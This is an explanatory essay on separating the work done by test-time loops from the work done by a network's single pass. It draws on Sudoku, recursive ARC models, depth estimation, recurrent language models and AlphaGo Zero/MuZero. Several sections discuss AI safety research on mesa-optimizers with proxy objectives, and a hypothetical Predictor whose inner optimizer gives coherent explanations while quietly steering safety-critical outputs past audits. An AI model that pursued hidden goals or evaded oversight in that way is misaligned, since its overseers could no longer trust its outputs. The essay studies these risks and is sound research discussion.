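# Measuring how much work explicit iteration does and how much a network does in one forward pass

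## Loops, networks and the places where optimization can happen

Many AI systems combine a trained neural network with a procedure that runs repeatedly during use. Programs that play Go and chess pair a network's estimate of a position with a search through possible moves. Language models write long chains of reasoning, or many candidate answers, before giving a final answer. That answer is usually better than the one the network would give immediately, and researchers try to measure how much of its quality the repeated procedure adds and how much the network had already computed. AI safety researchers care about this because people can often read the procedure line by line, while nobody can yet read a large network's weights that way. If the search for a high-scoring answer happens in the procedure, people can check what the system is optimizing for.

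A Sudoku solver has all the parts. A neural network takes the clues and fills every blank cell in one forward evaluation, a *single pass*. In this role it is a *proposal network*: it supplies a starting answer (in other systems, several candidates, or guidance on where to look). A second program, the *loop*, then changes the grid step by step to reduce the number of rule violations. The nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes make 27 units, so one way to count violations is

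E(grid) = sum over the 27 units of (9 − number of different digits in the unit).

E is zero exactly when every unit holds all nine digits. The solver's *stated objective* is E, the function that the designers say the loop improves, written down so that anyone can evaluate it. A simple loop tries every digit in every non-clue cell, makes the single change that lowers E most, and repeats until no change lowers E. The final grid is the *converged output*.

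A grid of random digits has an E of about 84 on average. Suppose the network gets everything right except for two digits that it swaps within one row of one box. Two columns now lack a digit each, so E is 2. Correcting either cell fixes one column but leaves the row and the box each short of a digit, so E rises to 3. Every other single-cell change also raises E. A loop that changes one cell at a time therefore stops where it began and contributes nothing, while a loop that exchanges pairs of cells solves the puzzle in one step. The network and the objective are the same in both cases, so any figure for "the loop's share" describes a particular network with a particular loop.

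One could also drop the loop by running a slow exhaustive search on a million puzzles, then training a network on the resulting pairs of puzzle and solution until it gives the solution directly. This is called *amortization*, which means training a network to give in one pass an answer that would otherwise need a fresh optimization for each input. Building such a solver takes a lot of search, all of it done before the user's puzzle arrives.

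### Three kinds of loop

The Sudoku loop above has a hand-written update and a readable objective. So do gradient descent (each cell holds a probability for each digit, and each update moves down the slope of a smooth version of E), tree search (fill a cell, continue, backtrack on contradiction) and Monte Carlo sampling. Someone who plots answer quality against the number of steps for such a loop knows what rule produced each change, but how to interpret the plot depends on the rule. For example, a standard Monte Carlo sampler accepts a change that raises E by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that the programmer sets. The sampler is designed to visit grids in proportion to exp(−E/T), so some of its steps make the grid worse, and a test that required improvement at every step would fail a correct sampler.

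A learned loop replaces the written rule with a network that takes the current grid, and usually some hidden state, and outputs a revised grid. The network uses the same weights at every step. Training adjusts them until the final grid matches the known solution, and the update doesn't have to calculate E. If E falls over twenty steps, the weights may encode a search over grids, a chain of deductions like those human solvers make, or a gradual drift towards patterns common in the training data. The curve of quality against steps can look the same in all three cases.

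In sampling followed by selection, the network produces many complete grids and a checker keeps the one with the fewest violations, without revising any of them. If each independent sample is correct with probability p, at least one of k samples is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a network that succeeds 5% of the time reaches about 92% with 50 samples. Measured by success rate, this is a large gain from the loop, but the loop's share of the work is much smaller when measured in bits. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical paper on optimizers that training itself produces, defines optimization power in bits as the number of times an optimizer can halve the space of possibilities. A puzzle with 50 blanks has 9^50 fillings, so picking out the one solution takes about 158 bits. A network that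 is right one time in twenty supplies about 154 of those bits and leaves a little over 4 for the selection step. Bits measure how far the possibilities have narrowed, not how hard the narrowing was, and the last 4 may well be the difficult ones. Any claim about where the work happens should therefore be stated with the measure used.

### Three places for the optimization

The work of finding a good grid can happen at test time, in the loop or, if the forward pass carries out some kind of search, inside the network. It can also have happened during training, with the results stored in the weights as rules of thumb.

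Internal search and stored results are hard to tell apart from outside. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. This definition depends on internal structure, so behaviour does not settle whether a system meets it. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no optimization algorithm, because its designer did the optimizing. They add that most image classifiers don't run one either. When training does produce a network that searches, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer* and its internal criterion the *mesa-objective*. *Learned internal optimization* is a plainer term for search that training has produced inside the network's own computation.

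When should one expect it? Their argument is a small budget calculation. Let training have P bits of optimization power to spend on a task with N different instances, each of which needs its own solution. Building a network that can perform x bits of search at run time costs f(x) of the budget. Training spreads the rest over all instances, while the run-time search goes entirely to the instance at hand, so each instance receives

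(P − f(x))/N + x.

An extra bit of run-time search is worth building as long as training spends fewer than N bits on it, where N is the number of instances. This favors storing answers when there are few instances and searching when there are many, and Sudoku has about 6.7 × 10^21 completed grids. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable simplifications, and its assumption that every instance needs separate treatment is false for Sudoku, since all puzzles share the same rules. But the direction of the argument seems right, and it implies that writing a search loop by hand removes some of the pressure to learn one, because the programmer supplies x bits of search without training having to spend f(x) bits to build them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded tree search "might" reduce the benefit of learned optimization in this way. They expect memory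 carried from step to step to have the opposite effect because it gives the network more time to compute, which makes hidden search more likely in learned loops than in single passes.

A loop that runs for many steps is not necessarily optimizing the stated objective. A learned loop's network could compute the whole solution in its first step, hold it in the hidden state, and then write one more correct digit into the grid at each later step. If a blank counts as a missing digit, E starts at 150 for a puzzle with 50 blanks and falls by exactly 3 with each digit written, one each for the row, the column and the box. The stated objective would improve steadily, and stopping early would give a much worse grid, even though the later steps only copy out an answer computed in the first.

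### Why the place matters

Anyone can read a hand-written loop, evaluate its objective on any grid and confirm that the update does what its author intended. None of these checks carries over to a search that training has put inside a network. Training selects networks by their outputs, so it can select any internal objective that yields good outputs on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

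The paper is openly speculative. In 2019 its authors expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then, and they conceded that it would be hard to say whether a given model was an "optimizer" without a precise general definition of the term. Researchers have since reported signs of look-ahead inside a game-playing network, so internal search is no longer purely hypothetical.

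A readable loop does not remove the problem, because reading it does not show what the network does. If a Sudoku has so few clues that it has a thousand solutions, all of them have E = 0, and the loop accepts whichever one the network produces. The network's weights determine which one that is, and a proof that the loop always reaches E = 0 would not constrain this choice. A bias toward certain Sudoku solutions is harmless, but a stated objective for a plan or a piece of software also leaves many answers tied, and the choice among those could matter a good deal.

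### Scientist AI and the separation of prediction from agency

The same worry about spare choices shapes the most developed proposal for keeping agency out of a trained network, the "Scientist AI" described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). This system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. A world model generates causal theories, weighted by how well they fit the data and how short they are, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Calculating that probability exactly would mean summing over exponentially many possibilities. Monte Carlo sampling could approximate the sum with a test-time loop, but the authors consider it slow and often inaccurate, so they propose amortizing the calculation by training a neural network to give the probability directly. An optional run-time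 stage refines the estimate by generating explanations, and they compare this stage to the tree search in the Go program AlphaGo. Most of the computation in this design is therefore in training and in the weights, where it is hardest to read, and the authors rely on other features to keep the system safe.

They hold that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness together. The design removes goal-directedness and limits action to outputting probabilities. The training objective depends only on a fixed dataset, not on events in the world. The inference machine keeps no memory between queries, and each well-posed query has a single correct probability, so there are no equally correct answers among which a hidden goal could influence the choice.

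Bengio and colleagues then go through the ways agency might get back in:

- A system that maximized its long-term accuracy would have a reason to make the world more predictable.
- Some predictions make themselves true, so several different answers could each be correct once given.
- If a question assumes something with probability zero, every answer satisfies the training objective equally well.
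- A theory that fits the data might carry hidden goals along with it.
- A user could wrap the system in a loop that repeatedly asks what an agent would do next and then does it.

They propose handling predictions that affect their own outcome by asking about a hypothetical world in which the system's answer has no influence. They would reject contradictory questions. To counter hidden goals, they point to the preference for short theories, under which ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any data. They say this threat needs more research. When a user builds a loop around the network, the agency comes from code outside the network, which people could at least read. As a defence, they propose using a second copy of the system to estimate the harm of each question or answer.

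*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, places agency in that outer code. A "scaffold" of explicit, audited code makes the decisions, and the network, now called the Predictor, only supplies probabilities. The Predictor can answer in a single pass or with the help of an "Explainer", a learned model that proposes intermediate statements, much like the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor rates each statement, and the system averages over several such samples. Training must be "consequence-invariant", which means that nothing that happens after a prediction is issued may be used to reward or select the Predictor.

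The authors give a statistical reply to the 2019 paper's objection that training might produce an inner optimizer anyway. The harms they consider would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries. They bound the probability that training yields such a Predictor by multiplying the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss by the amount by which training can inflate that share. The theorem holds given its assumptions, but the authors argue that both factors are small without proving it, and they acknowledge in an appendix that the rarity argument can fail if dangerous errors barely affect the loss. The remaining risk they identify is an inner optimizer in the weights that gives coherent explanations while steering the safety-critical outputs. They reply that such an optimizer would have to either be visible in the explanations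 or increase training loss through its deviations.

That may be true, but it is a claim about the inside of the network, so auditing the scaffold cannot confirm it. Bengio and colleagues suggest taking Predictors with equal loss and testing whether gradients, curvature or other quantities available to the training process can distinguish those that behave dangerously on a proxy task. If they can, training could favour dangerous Predictors by accident. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, keep the same division of labour but add independent verification, runtime monitoring and human approval around the Predictor. In their example, a scaffold proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the chance that it repairs the flaw, interrupts a service or creates a new vulnerability. A separate layer then compares those estimates with preset thresholds before letting the patch through.

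## Cutting the number of steps in networks that refine their own answers

The easiest way to measure a loop's contribution is to stop it early and score its current answer. Repeating this for every number of steps gives the *iteration curve*, which plots answer quality against the number of steps allowed at test time. Networks that refine their own answers suit this test because an output layer can usually decode an answer from any intermediate state.

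Write Q_t for the quality after t steps, T for the last step and Q_0 for a baseline. The share of the gain that comes after the first step is

share = (Q_T − Q_1)/(Q_T − Q_0).

Q_1 represents the single pass. The share is 0 if the first step already reaches the final quality, and 1 if the first step is no better than the baseline. Whoever does the calculation has to choose the baseline, Q_0, which could be, for example, a score of zero, random guessing, the loop's starting state or a simpler method for the same task.

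One long run supplies every Q_t only if each update depends on earlier states alone. A sampler that lowers its temperature on a schedule set by the planned number of steps breaks this condition, because the first 10 steps of a 100-step run differ from a 10-step run. The experimenter then needs a separate run for each length.

### A worked example

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new one. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2025, has only 7 million parameters and attempts these puzzles by updating a hidden state several times and decoding a whole grid from it. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) decoded an answer from a public copy of the model after every recursion step on 400 evaluation tasks. Accuracy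 was 38.25% after the first step, 40.38% after the second, 40.13% after the third and 40.50% after the fourth, the last step used in training, and it did not change when they continued to six steps.

With a baseline of zero, the later steps account for 5.6% of the gain, or (40.50 − 38.25)/40.50. Roye-Azar and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same benchmark in a deliberately simple way, and it scored 2.15%. With that score as the baseline, the share is 5.9%.

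The 2.25-point gain is nine tasks out of 400. The full configuration scored 40.00% in another experiment in the same paper, so the half-point differences between steps two and four are probably noise. The model could have gained nine solutions and lost none, or gained thirty and lost twenty-one, and we would need per-puzzle trajectories to tell which. Still, Roye-Azar and colleagues seem right that this model behaves more like a single-pass system with light correction than like a long reasoning process. They limit the claim to this checkpoint, and the strongest TRM in the original work used six recursion cycles, not four.

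A share this low means that the network has mostly found the answer by the end of the first step, so inspecting the later steps would reveal little of the optimization. A high share would be weaker evidence that the optimization happens in the loop, because a network can compute an answer early and write it out slowly.

### How the baseline and the metric change the share

The two TRM baselines gave nearly the same share only because both are far below 40%. The depth-estimation system in *FocusAnchor* (Ganj, Su and Guo, 2026) gives much less stable results. It estimates the distance from the camera to every visible surface, using several photos of one scene focused at different distances. A frozen network first turns a single sharp image into a depth map whose scale is unreliable, and a recurrent network then corrects the map over 16 steps. On 50 validation scenes, the average error as a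 fraction of the true distance was 0.485 at the start, 0.110 after one step, 0.089 after four and 0.073 after sixteen.

The system can also produce a depth map from the focus evidence alone, without the loop, and this map has an error of 0.141. It is a reasonable baseline too. One can also measure improvement by the ratio of errors instead of the difference, which means putting the logarithm of the error into the formula. The share due to steps 2 to 16 then comes out as follows:

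| Baseline | Share, using the error | Share, using the log of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting depth map (0.485) | 9% | 22% |
| Focus evidence without the loop (0.141) | 54% | 62% |

All four figures come from the same run of the same network. The starting depth map is a poor baseline for measuring how much iteration contributes, because the frozen network received only one image. The loop's first step adds the focus evidence to the depth map. Much of the drop from 0.485 to 0.110 therefore reflects new data rather than refinement. Any loop that uses data the proposal network lacked will appear powerful on its first step for the same reason.

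Percentages reported for successive steps can have different baselines. Ganj and colleagues report that the first four steps cut the error by 82% and that the remaining steps cut it by a further 18%. The 18% is a share of the 0.089 error left after the first four steps. The first four steps therefore account for about 96% of the total reduction, and the remaining steps for about 4%.

The share also loses its meaning when the final error is higher than the starting error, because the denominator of the formula is then negative. This happened with a variant of the system that used only two photos, on a dataset where the starting map already had the correct depth range. Its final error was 19% higher than at the start. The raw curve and the baseline should therefore always appear next to the share.

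### Removing steps from a trained model and training without them

An iteration curve describes only one set of weights. A network trained without the extra steps can score very differently. The clearest case is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network from the Singapore laboratory Sapient. It became widely known in June 2025 for a reported score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. HRM predicts a grid, then uses a learned score to decide whether to stop or refine the prediction in another round.

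ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, checked the result. HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks, which ARC Prize considered impressive for so small a model. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports the organization's follow-up tests, which first varied the maximum number of rounds during training. Going from one round (no refinement) to two (one refinement) added 13 points. Going from one round to eight doubled the score on the public evaluation tasks. These results suggest that HRM works because it refines its answers.

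The analysts then trained a model with up to 16 rounds and tested it with 1, 4, 8 and 16. With one round, which involves no refinement, it scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one round. Adding more rounds at test time had a smaller effect.

Write A(m, n) for the accuracy of a model trained with m rounds and run with n. Then

A(16, 16) − A(1, 1) = [A(16, 16) − A(16, 1)] + [A(16, 1) − A(1, 1)].

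Let A(m, n) be the accuracy of a model trained with m rounds of refinement and tested with n. Cutting steps at test time measures A(16, 16) − A(16, 1), while retraining without the loop measures the total gain, A(16, 16) − A(1, 1). The difference between the two, A(16, 1) − A(1, 1), is how much training with the loop improves the single pass. If the full model scores about 40% on the public tasks and the one-round model about half that, the total gain is roughly 20 points. More than 15 of these are already present in the single pass, which leaves fewer than 5 for refinement at test time. These figures are rounded, but the imbalance is large enough that rounding doesn't change the conclusion.

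A plausible explanation is that HRM's training scores the answer at many steps, which rewards the first step for producing an answer close to the later ones. The loop would then act partly as a training method, and the network would learn to do in its first step what had previously taken several, much as in amortization. The ARC Prize experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

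The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. FocusAnchor's first four steps correct the overall scale of the depth map. When Ganj and colleagues disabled these steps in the finished model, the error on the validation scenes rose by 57%, from 0.0731 to 0.115. When they retrained the model without the steps, on a shorter schedule, the error rose by only 12%, from 0.0813 to 0.0914. The finished model relied on the scale steps, while the retrained one presumably learned to do much of the correction elsewhere. On another dataset, NYU Depth V2, the two increases were almost equal, at 17% and 16%.

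Reducing the number of steps at test time shows whether a finished system can use less computing time. Deciding whether to build the loop requires a comparison with a model retrained to use fewer steps. The test-time cut is also the relevant test for locating the computation in a deployed system, because it leaves the weights unchanged. It can still mislead if the model never learned to produce a usable answer after so few steps.

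Retraining also tends to change more than the number of steps. In *One Pass Is Not Enough*, Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026) studied image generators that first map random noise to a "style" vector and then decode it into an image. They replaced the usual single-pass mapper with a recursive one of 16 steps. FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), fell from 5.69 to 3.97 on a standard set of small images. Running the finished model for 8 steps gave 4.04, and both 32 and 64 steps gave 3.94. The last 8 of the 16 steps therefore contribute only 4% of the improvement over the old mapper. The sweep started at 8 steps, so it doesn't measure how much the first step contributes. The recursive mapper also uses a different kind of block from the network it replaced, which may account for some of the improvement.

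ARC Prize tested how much HRM's architecture contributes to its score by putting an ordinary transformer of the same size into the same pipeline. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, and it matched HRM when both used one round. HRM's hierarchical design, in which a slow module guides a fast one, therefore explains little of the score. Both modules also iterate within each round, so the "single pass" in these experiments still includes some iteration.

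### Several loops in one system

The TRM results show that "test-time compute", which people often use to describe all computation after training, is too coarse a label. To produce the official TRM score, the pipeline runs the model on 1,000 variants of each puzzle, made by changing colors and rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids, then takes a majority vote. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that accuracy was 40.00% with this procedure and 29.25% with one run on the unaltered puzzle.

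The vote therefore adds 10.75 points, nearly five times the 2.25 points that recursion adds. Every score on the recursion curve already includes the vote, so the 38.25% "after one step" comes from a thousand single-step runs rather than one forward pass.

The experiments leave out the combination of one recursion step and no vote. If that combination scored 28%, recursion would add little with or without the vote. If it scored 15%, recursion would add about 14 points to a single run, and the vote would mask this gain by correcting the same errors. Separating the effects of two loops requires testing all four combinations, and even then the separate effects may not sum to the total gain.

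*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example of iterations inside a network replacing iterations of an outer loop. A network of about 800,000 parameters solves puzzles inside an outer procedure that makes guesses and calls the network again. The experimenters trained separate versions with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 internal iterations per call. Accuracy rose from 47.9% with one iteration to 93.4% with two and 99.7% with four, then stayed near 100%. The number of calls per solved puzzle was 169, 31.6, 7.7, 3.5 and 3.9, respectively. Multiplying calls by iterations gives roughly 169, 63, 31, 28 and 62 internal iterations per solved puzzle, so the version with 8 per call used the fewest. No version returned a wrong answer; the failures were puzzles on which the solver ran out of time. The solver appears to depend mostly on the outer loop when the network has one internal iteration,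 and very little when it has eight. The versions with fewer iterations also received less training compute, which may explain some of the gap in accuracy.

The ARC systems also iterate during training, before any refinement steps are counted. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the new input grid and an identifier for the puzzle, but not the example pairs. It learns what each identifier means from those pairs during training. Training therefore includes the evaluation tasks' example pairs, though not their test answers. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only those 400 tasks, without the other 560, accuracy on the public set fell only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM in effect runs gradient descent on each task's examples to encode a program for the task in the weights.

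TRM depends on identifiers just as heavily. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the correct identifier with a blank or random one and left the grids and the vote unchanged, accuracy fell to zero. They suggest that the identifier may act as a key that retrieves a stored, task-specific program, but they did not look inside the network to check. If they are right, most of the search for each puzzle's rule happened during training, so an iteration curve for the recursion steps could not show it.

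### Curves that rise and then fall

So far, T has been the number of steps the designers chose. That choice matters for some models because quality peaks and then declines as steps are added. *AllTracker* (Harley, You and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that follows every pixel of one video frame through the rest of the video. The network first assumes that nothing moves, then repeatedly revises its estimate. Its accuracy across nine benchmarks was 62.1 out of 100 after one step, already better than most competing trackers. Accuracy reached 66.1 at the default of four steps, peaked at five and then began to drop. The network had been trained with three or four steps.

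FocusAnchor also becomes less accurate on some data when it runs for more steps. Its recurrent network was trained with 12 steps and normally runs for 16. At 32 steps, the error rose by 1% to 3% on two datasets and fell by at most 1% on a third. Ganj and colleagues suggest that training with so few steps may be one reason.

A peak in accuracy complicates the share formula because Q_T then depends on which T is chosen, and choosing the best T on the test data would overstate the loop's contribution. The peak is also evidence that the update rule does not reduce the true error at every step. A network whose answers get worse after step five may be improving some internal quantity that only roughly tracks accuracy, or it may have learned a fixed routine of a few corrections, with no defined behavior afterwards.

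For some tasks the right number of steps depends on the input. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) describes a small recurrent network trained to track items through a sequence of swaps, using one iteration per swap. On sequences of 20 to 40 swaps, longer than any in training, it got 20.0% entirely right with one iteration per swap and 29.4% with a quarter more iterations. Beyond some point, more iterations made the results worse. This test used a single training run, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

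In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which networks would stay accurate when run for more steps than in training. They trained several small architectures for 16 steps on easy puzzles and ran them for up to 128 steps on harder ones. They also measured whether nearby hidden states in each trained network move together or apart as the loop runs, and classed the network as settling, marginal or drifting. On hard Sudokus, a settling network's score rose from 0.19 at 16 steps to 0.34 with more steps. Settling networks held steady at 0.92 on a task that involved finding which points in a graph are connected. On long additions, marginal networks scored 0.95 at 32 steps but 0.05 at 128.

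The training objective includes a term that penalizes movement of the hidden state in the final step, which teaches the network to keep that state steady once it has an answer. Without this term, the Sudoku network's hidden state drifted and its score on the hard puzzles fell from 0.34 to 0.03.

Viakhirev and colleagues also prove a condition under which further steps cannot change the answer. Let δ_t be the distance the hidden state moves at step t, R_t the sum of these distances from step t onward, and μ the distance the state could move in any direction without changing the decoded answer. If R_t < μ, the state cannot move far enough to change the answer. If R_t is infinite, the answer can still change after any finite number of steps without a change. For example, a state that starts at distance D from a decision boundary and moves toward it by a constant c at each step keeps the same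 answer for about D/c steps and then flips. A flat iteration curve is therefore weak evidence that a loop has reached its converged output, unless the movements are also shrinking fast enough. The proof concerns only stability, so an answer that meets the condition can still be wrong.

Their Sudoku score also depends on the metric. Puzzles with many blanks often have several solutions, and any valid completion counts as correct in the 0.34 score. Accepting only the solution used to generate the puzzle would lower the score to 0.062.

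### Recurrent-depth language models

A recurrent-depth language model applies the same block of layers many times before producing each token. The best-known example is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025). Two layers process the input, then a core of four layers runs r times on a hidden state that starts as random noise, receiving the input again at every repetition. Two final layers produce the output. With r = 32, the model has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, r varied at random around an average of 32 so that the model would work at different depths.

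The same checkpoint improved with more repetitions, but unevenly across tests. Between r = 4 and r = 32, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 69.9% on easy science questions (ARC-Easy), from 36.1% to 65.2% on choosing a plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and from 23.3% to 31.4% on a broad knowledge test (MMLU). Random guessing scores 25% on each. With that as the baseline and Q_4 in place of Q_1, the repetitions after the fourth account for 28%, 72% and 126% of the gain. The last figure exceeds 100% because the model did worse than chance at r = 4. Training seldom used so few repetitions, and the final layers may be unable to decode such an early state, so a low score at r = 4 is weak evidence that the state holds nothing useful.

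In an earlier attempt at the same model, Geiping and colleagues noticed that its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was the same with 1 and 32 repetitions. The network had learned to ignore the incoming hidden state, so the extra repetitions didn't improve its predictions. They fixed this by changing the normalization and lowering the learning rate. Iteration curves are most useful for detecting failures like this one, because an architecture diagram would have shown a loop in both versions.

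Running Huginn for more repetitions than it averaged in training barely improves its accuracy. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems, as 26.7% with 8 repetitions, 38.2% with 16, 39.1% with 32 and 39.7% with 64. The increase from 32 to 64 amounts to about eight more problems solved, which could easily be chance. The model also writes out text as it solves these problems, so the repetitions are again only one of the loops it uses.

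HRM's lesson that the loop matters mainly during training does not hold for all models. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) adds recurrence to existing models, including a version of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama trained with four repetitions. On GSM8K, this version scored 17.6% with one repetition, 32.4% with two and 38.0% with four, and its score then stayed flat up to 32. A non-recurrent TinyLlama in the same comparison scored 26.6%. Cutting the looped model from four repetitions to one lowers its score by 20.4 points, but its advantage over the non-recurrent model is only 11.4 points. Training with the loop made the single pass 9 points worse, whereas in HRM it made the single pass more than 15 points better.

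The hidden state in these models can keep changing even when the curve is flat. Viakhirev and colleagues measured Huginn and classed it as non-settling, so it could still show the late flips described in their proof. Further training with an objective that needs no correct answers made it safe to run longer on a digit-copying test, raising accuracy at large depths from 0 to 100%. The training did not make the model better at using the extra steps to solve harder problems.

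## Comparing game-playing networks with and without search

Iteration is easier to separate from the network in game-playing programs than in networks that refine their own answers, because the loop is hand-written search code that calls the network many times before each move. An experimenter can remove the search, keep the weights, and let the network pick the move directly. Most published comparisons concern programs from the AI company DeepMind that use Monte Carlo tree search.

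### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The network takes a position and produces two outputs. The *policy prior* gives each legal move a probability P, which directs the search towards promising moves. The *value estimate*, v, predicts the result of the game, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end. The search builds a tree whose nodes are positions and whose edges are moves. Each edge stores P, the number of visits so far (N) and the average value found beyond it (Q). One trip through the tree is a simulation, and it has four steps:

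1. *Selection.* From the current position, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + U, where U = c · P · √(total visits to all moves from that position) / (1 + N). The constant c sets how much the program explores.
2. *Expansion.* On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it.
3. *Evaluation.* The network runs once on the new position and supplies v and the priors for its moves.
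4. *Backup.* The program retraces its path, adds one to each N and recalculates each Q as the average of all the values found below that move.

After a set number of simulations, the program plays the most visited move.

Suppose values run from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win) and c is 1. Move A has a prior of 0.8, 15 visits and a Q of 0.50. Move B has a prior of 0.2, one visit and a Q of 0.70. A scores 0.50 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.70, and B scores 0.70 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 1.10, so the next simulation explores B despite its low prior. If the network had valued the position after B at 0.05, B would have scored 0.45 and the next simulation would have explored A.

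Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the 0.70 came from the network. The rules supply a true result only at finished positions, which a search seldom reaches early in a game. So although the search loop is hand-written, the score it improves is mostly a *learned objective*, a trained model's estimate of what is good.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

The best-known comparison is in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), in which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. In a tournament at five seconds per move, the full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search, always choosing the move with the highest prior probability, reached 3,055.

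On the Elo scale, the probability that player a beats player b is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)),

where R is a player's rating. A gap of 2,130 points means that the raw network should win about one game in 211,000. Nobody played that many games. The figure is an extrapolation through players of intermediate strength, and it assumes that strength is transitive, so it is best read as "almost never".

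The raw network was still a strong player. Its rating was only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. Under the formula, the raw network would be expected to win about 37% of games between them.

Elo has no natural zero, since adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction. Expressing the gap as a share of total strength therefore requires a baseline player. A chart in Silver and Hassabis (2017), *AlphaGo Zero*, puts Crazy Stone, an older Go program, at about 1,900. Search accounts for 65% of the gain over this baseline.

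The raw rating also contains a great deal of search already. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move and recorded the share of visits that each move received, π. It also recorded the eventual winner, z. Training then adjusted the network's priors p and value v to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term teaches the network to predict the winner of games between players that search. The second teaches it to imitate the search's choice of move. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which provide better targets. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million such games. If a game lasts 200 moves on average, that makes about nine trillion simulations.

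This is amortization on a very large scale. The 2,130 points measure how much one more search adds to a network already trained on the results of all those earlier searches. They don't measure how well the network would play if it had never been trained on search results.

As with the Sudoku loop, the gain also depends on the network. Silver and colleagues combined several network designs with the same search and trained them on the same games. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual one added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks added around 600 more.

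### Separating search in training from search at test time

MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, made a fuller comparison possible. It plays video games as well as board games, because it learns its own model of what each action does. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that turns observations into a hidden vector, predicts the next vector and reward for any action, and predicts a policy and value from each vector. Tree search then runs over these vectors. This makes the loop harder to inspect than AlphaGo Zero's, where every node in the tree is a board position that a person can draw. MuZero's vectors need not represent real positions, and its search can even continue past the end of a game.

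Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched MuZero's search on or off separately for three purposes: supplying the targets that the policy learns to imitate, choosing the actions that generate training data, and choosing actions at test time. They used eight tasks and scaled the scores so that a randomly initialized policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 1. Nearly every figure is a median over ten training runs.

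| Task | Search for learning only | Search for acting in training only | Both | Added by search at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.001 | 0.277 | 0.326 | 0.674 |
| Cheetah (running) | 0.888 | 0.757 | 0.948 | 0.052 |
| Humanoid (standing) | 0.773 | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.123 |
| Hero (Atari) | 0.919 | 1.094 | 1.003 | −0.003 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 0.460 | 0.577 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
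| Minipacman | 0.676 | 1.049 | 0.968 | 0.032 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 0.694 | 0.000 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 0.488 | 0.345 | 0.555 | 0.445 |
| Median | 0.685 | 0.667 | 0.903 | 0.097 |

A minimal variant, which looked only one step ahead when computing learning targets and used no search to act, had a median of 0.467. Using search during training, both to compute learning targets and to choose actions, raised the median to 0.903, and search at test time added the last tenth. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search helps MuZero mainly during learning, which agrees with ARC Prize's finding about the refinement rounds in HRM.

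Test-time search was crucial in two tasks, Acrobot and Go, but the median does not reflect this. The mean contribution over the eight tasks is 0.19, twice the median. How large the contribution looks also depends on the scale. In Sokoban, test-time search raised the share of solved puzzles from 85% to 97%, which is a contribution of 0.119 on the scaled score but removes four-fifths of the failures. In Go, the score is the win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, and it rose from 40% to 72%. By the Elo formula, this is a gain of about 235 points, far below AlphaGo Zero's 2,130. The smaller board, smaller network and much shorter searches (150 simulations) probably all contribute to the difference.

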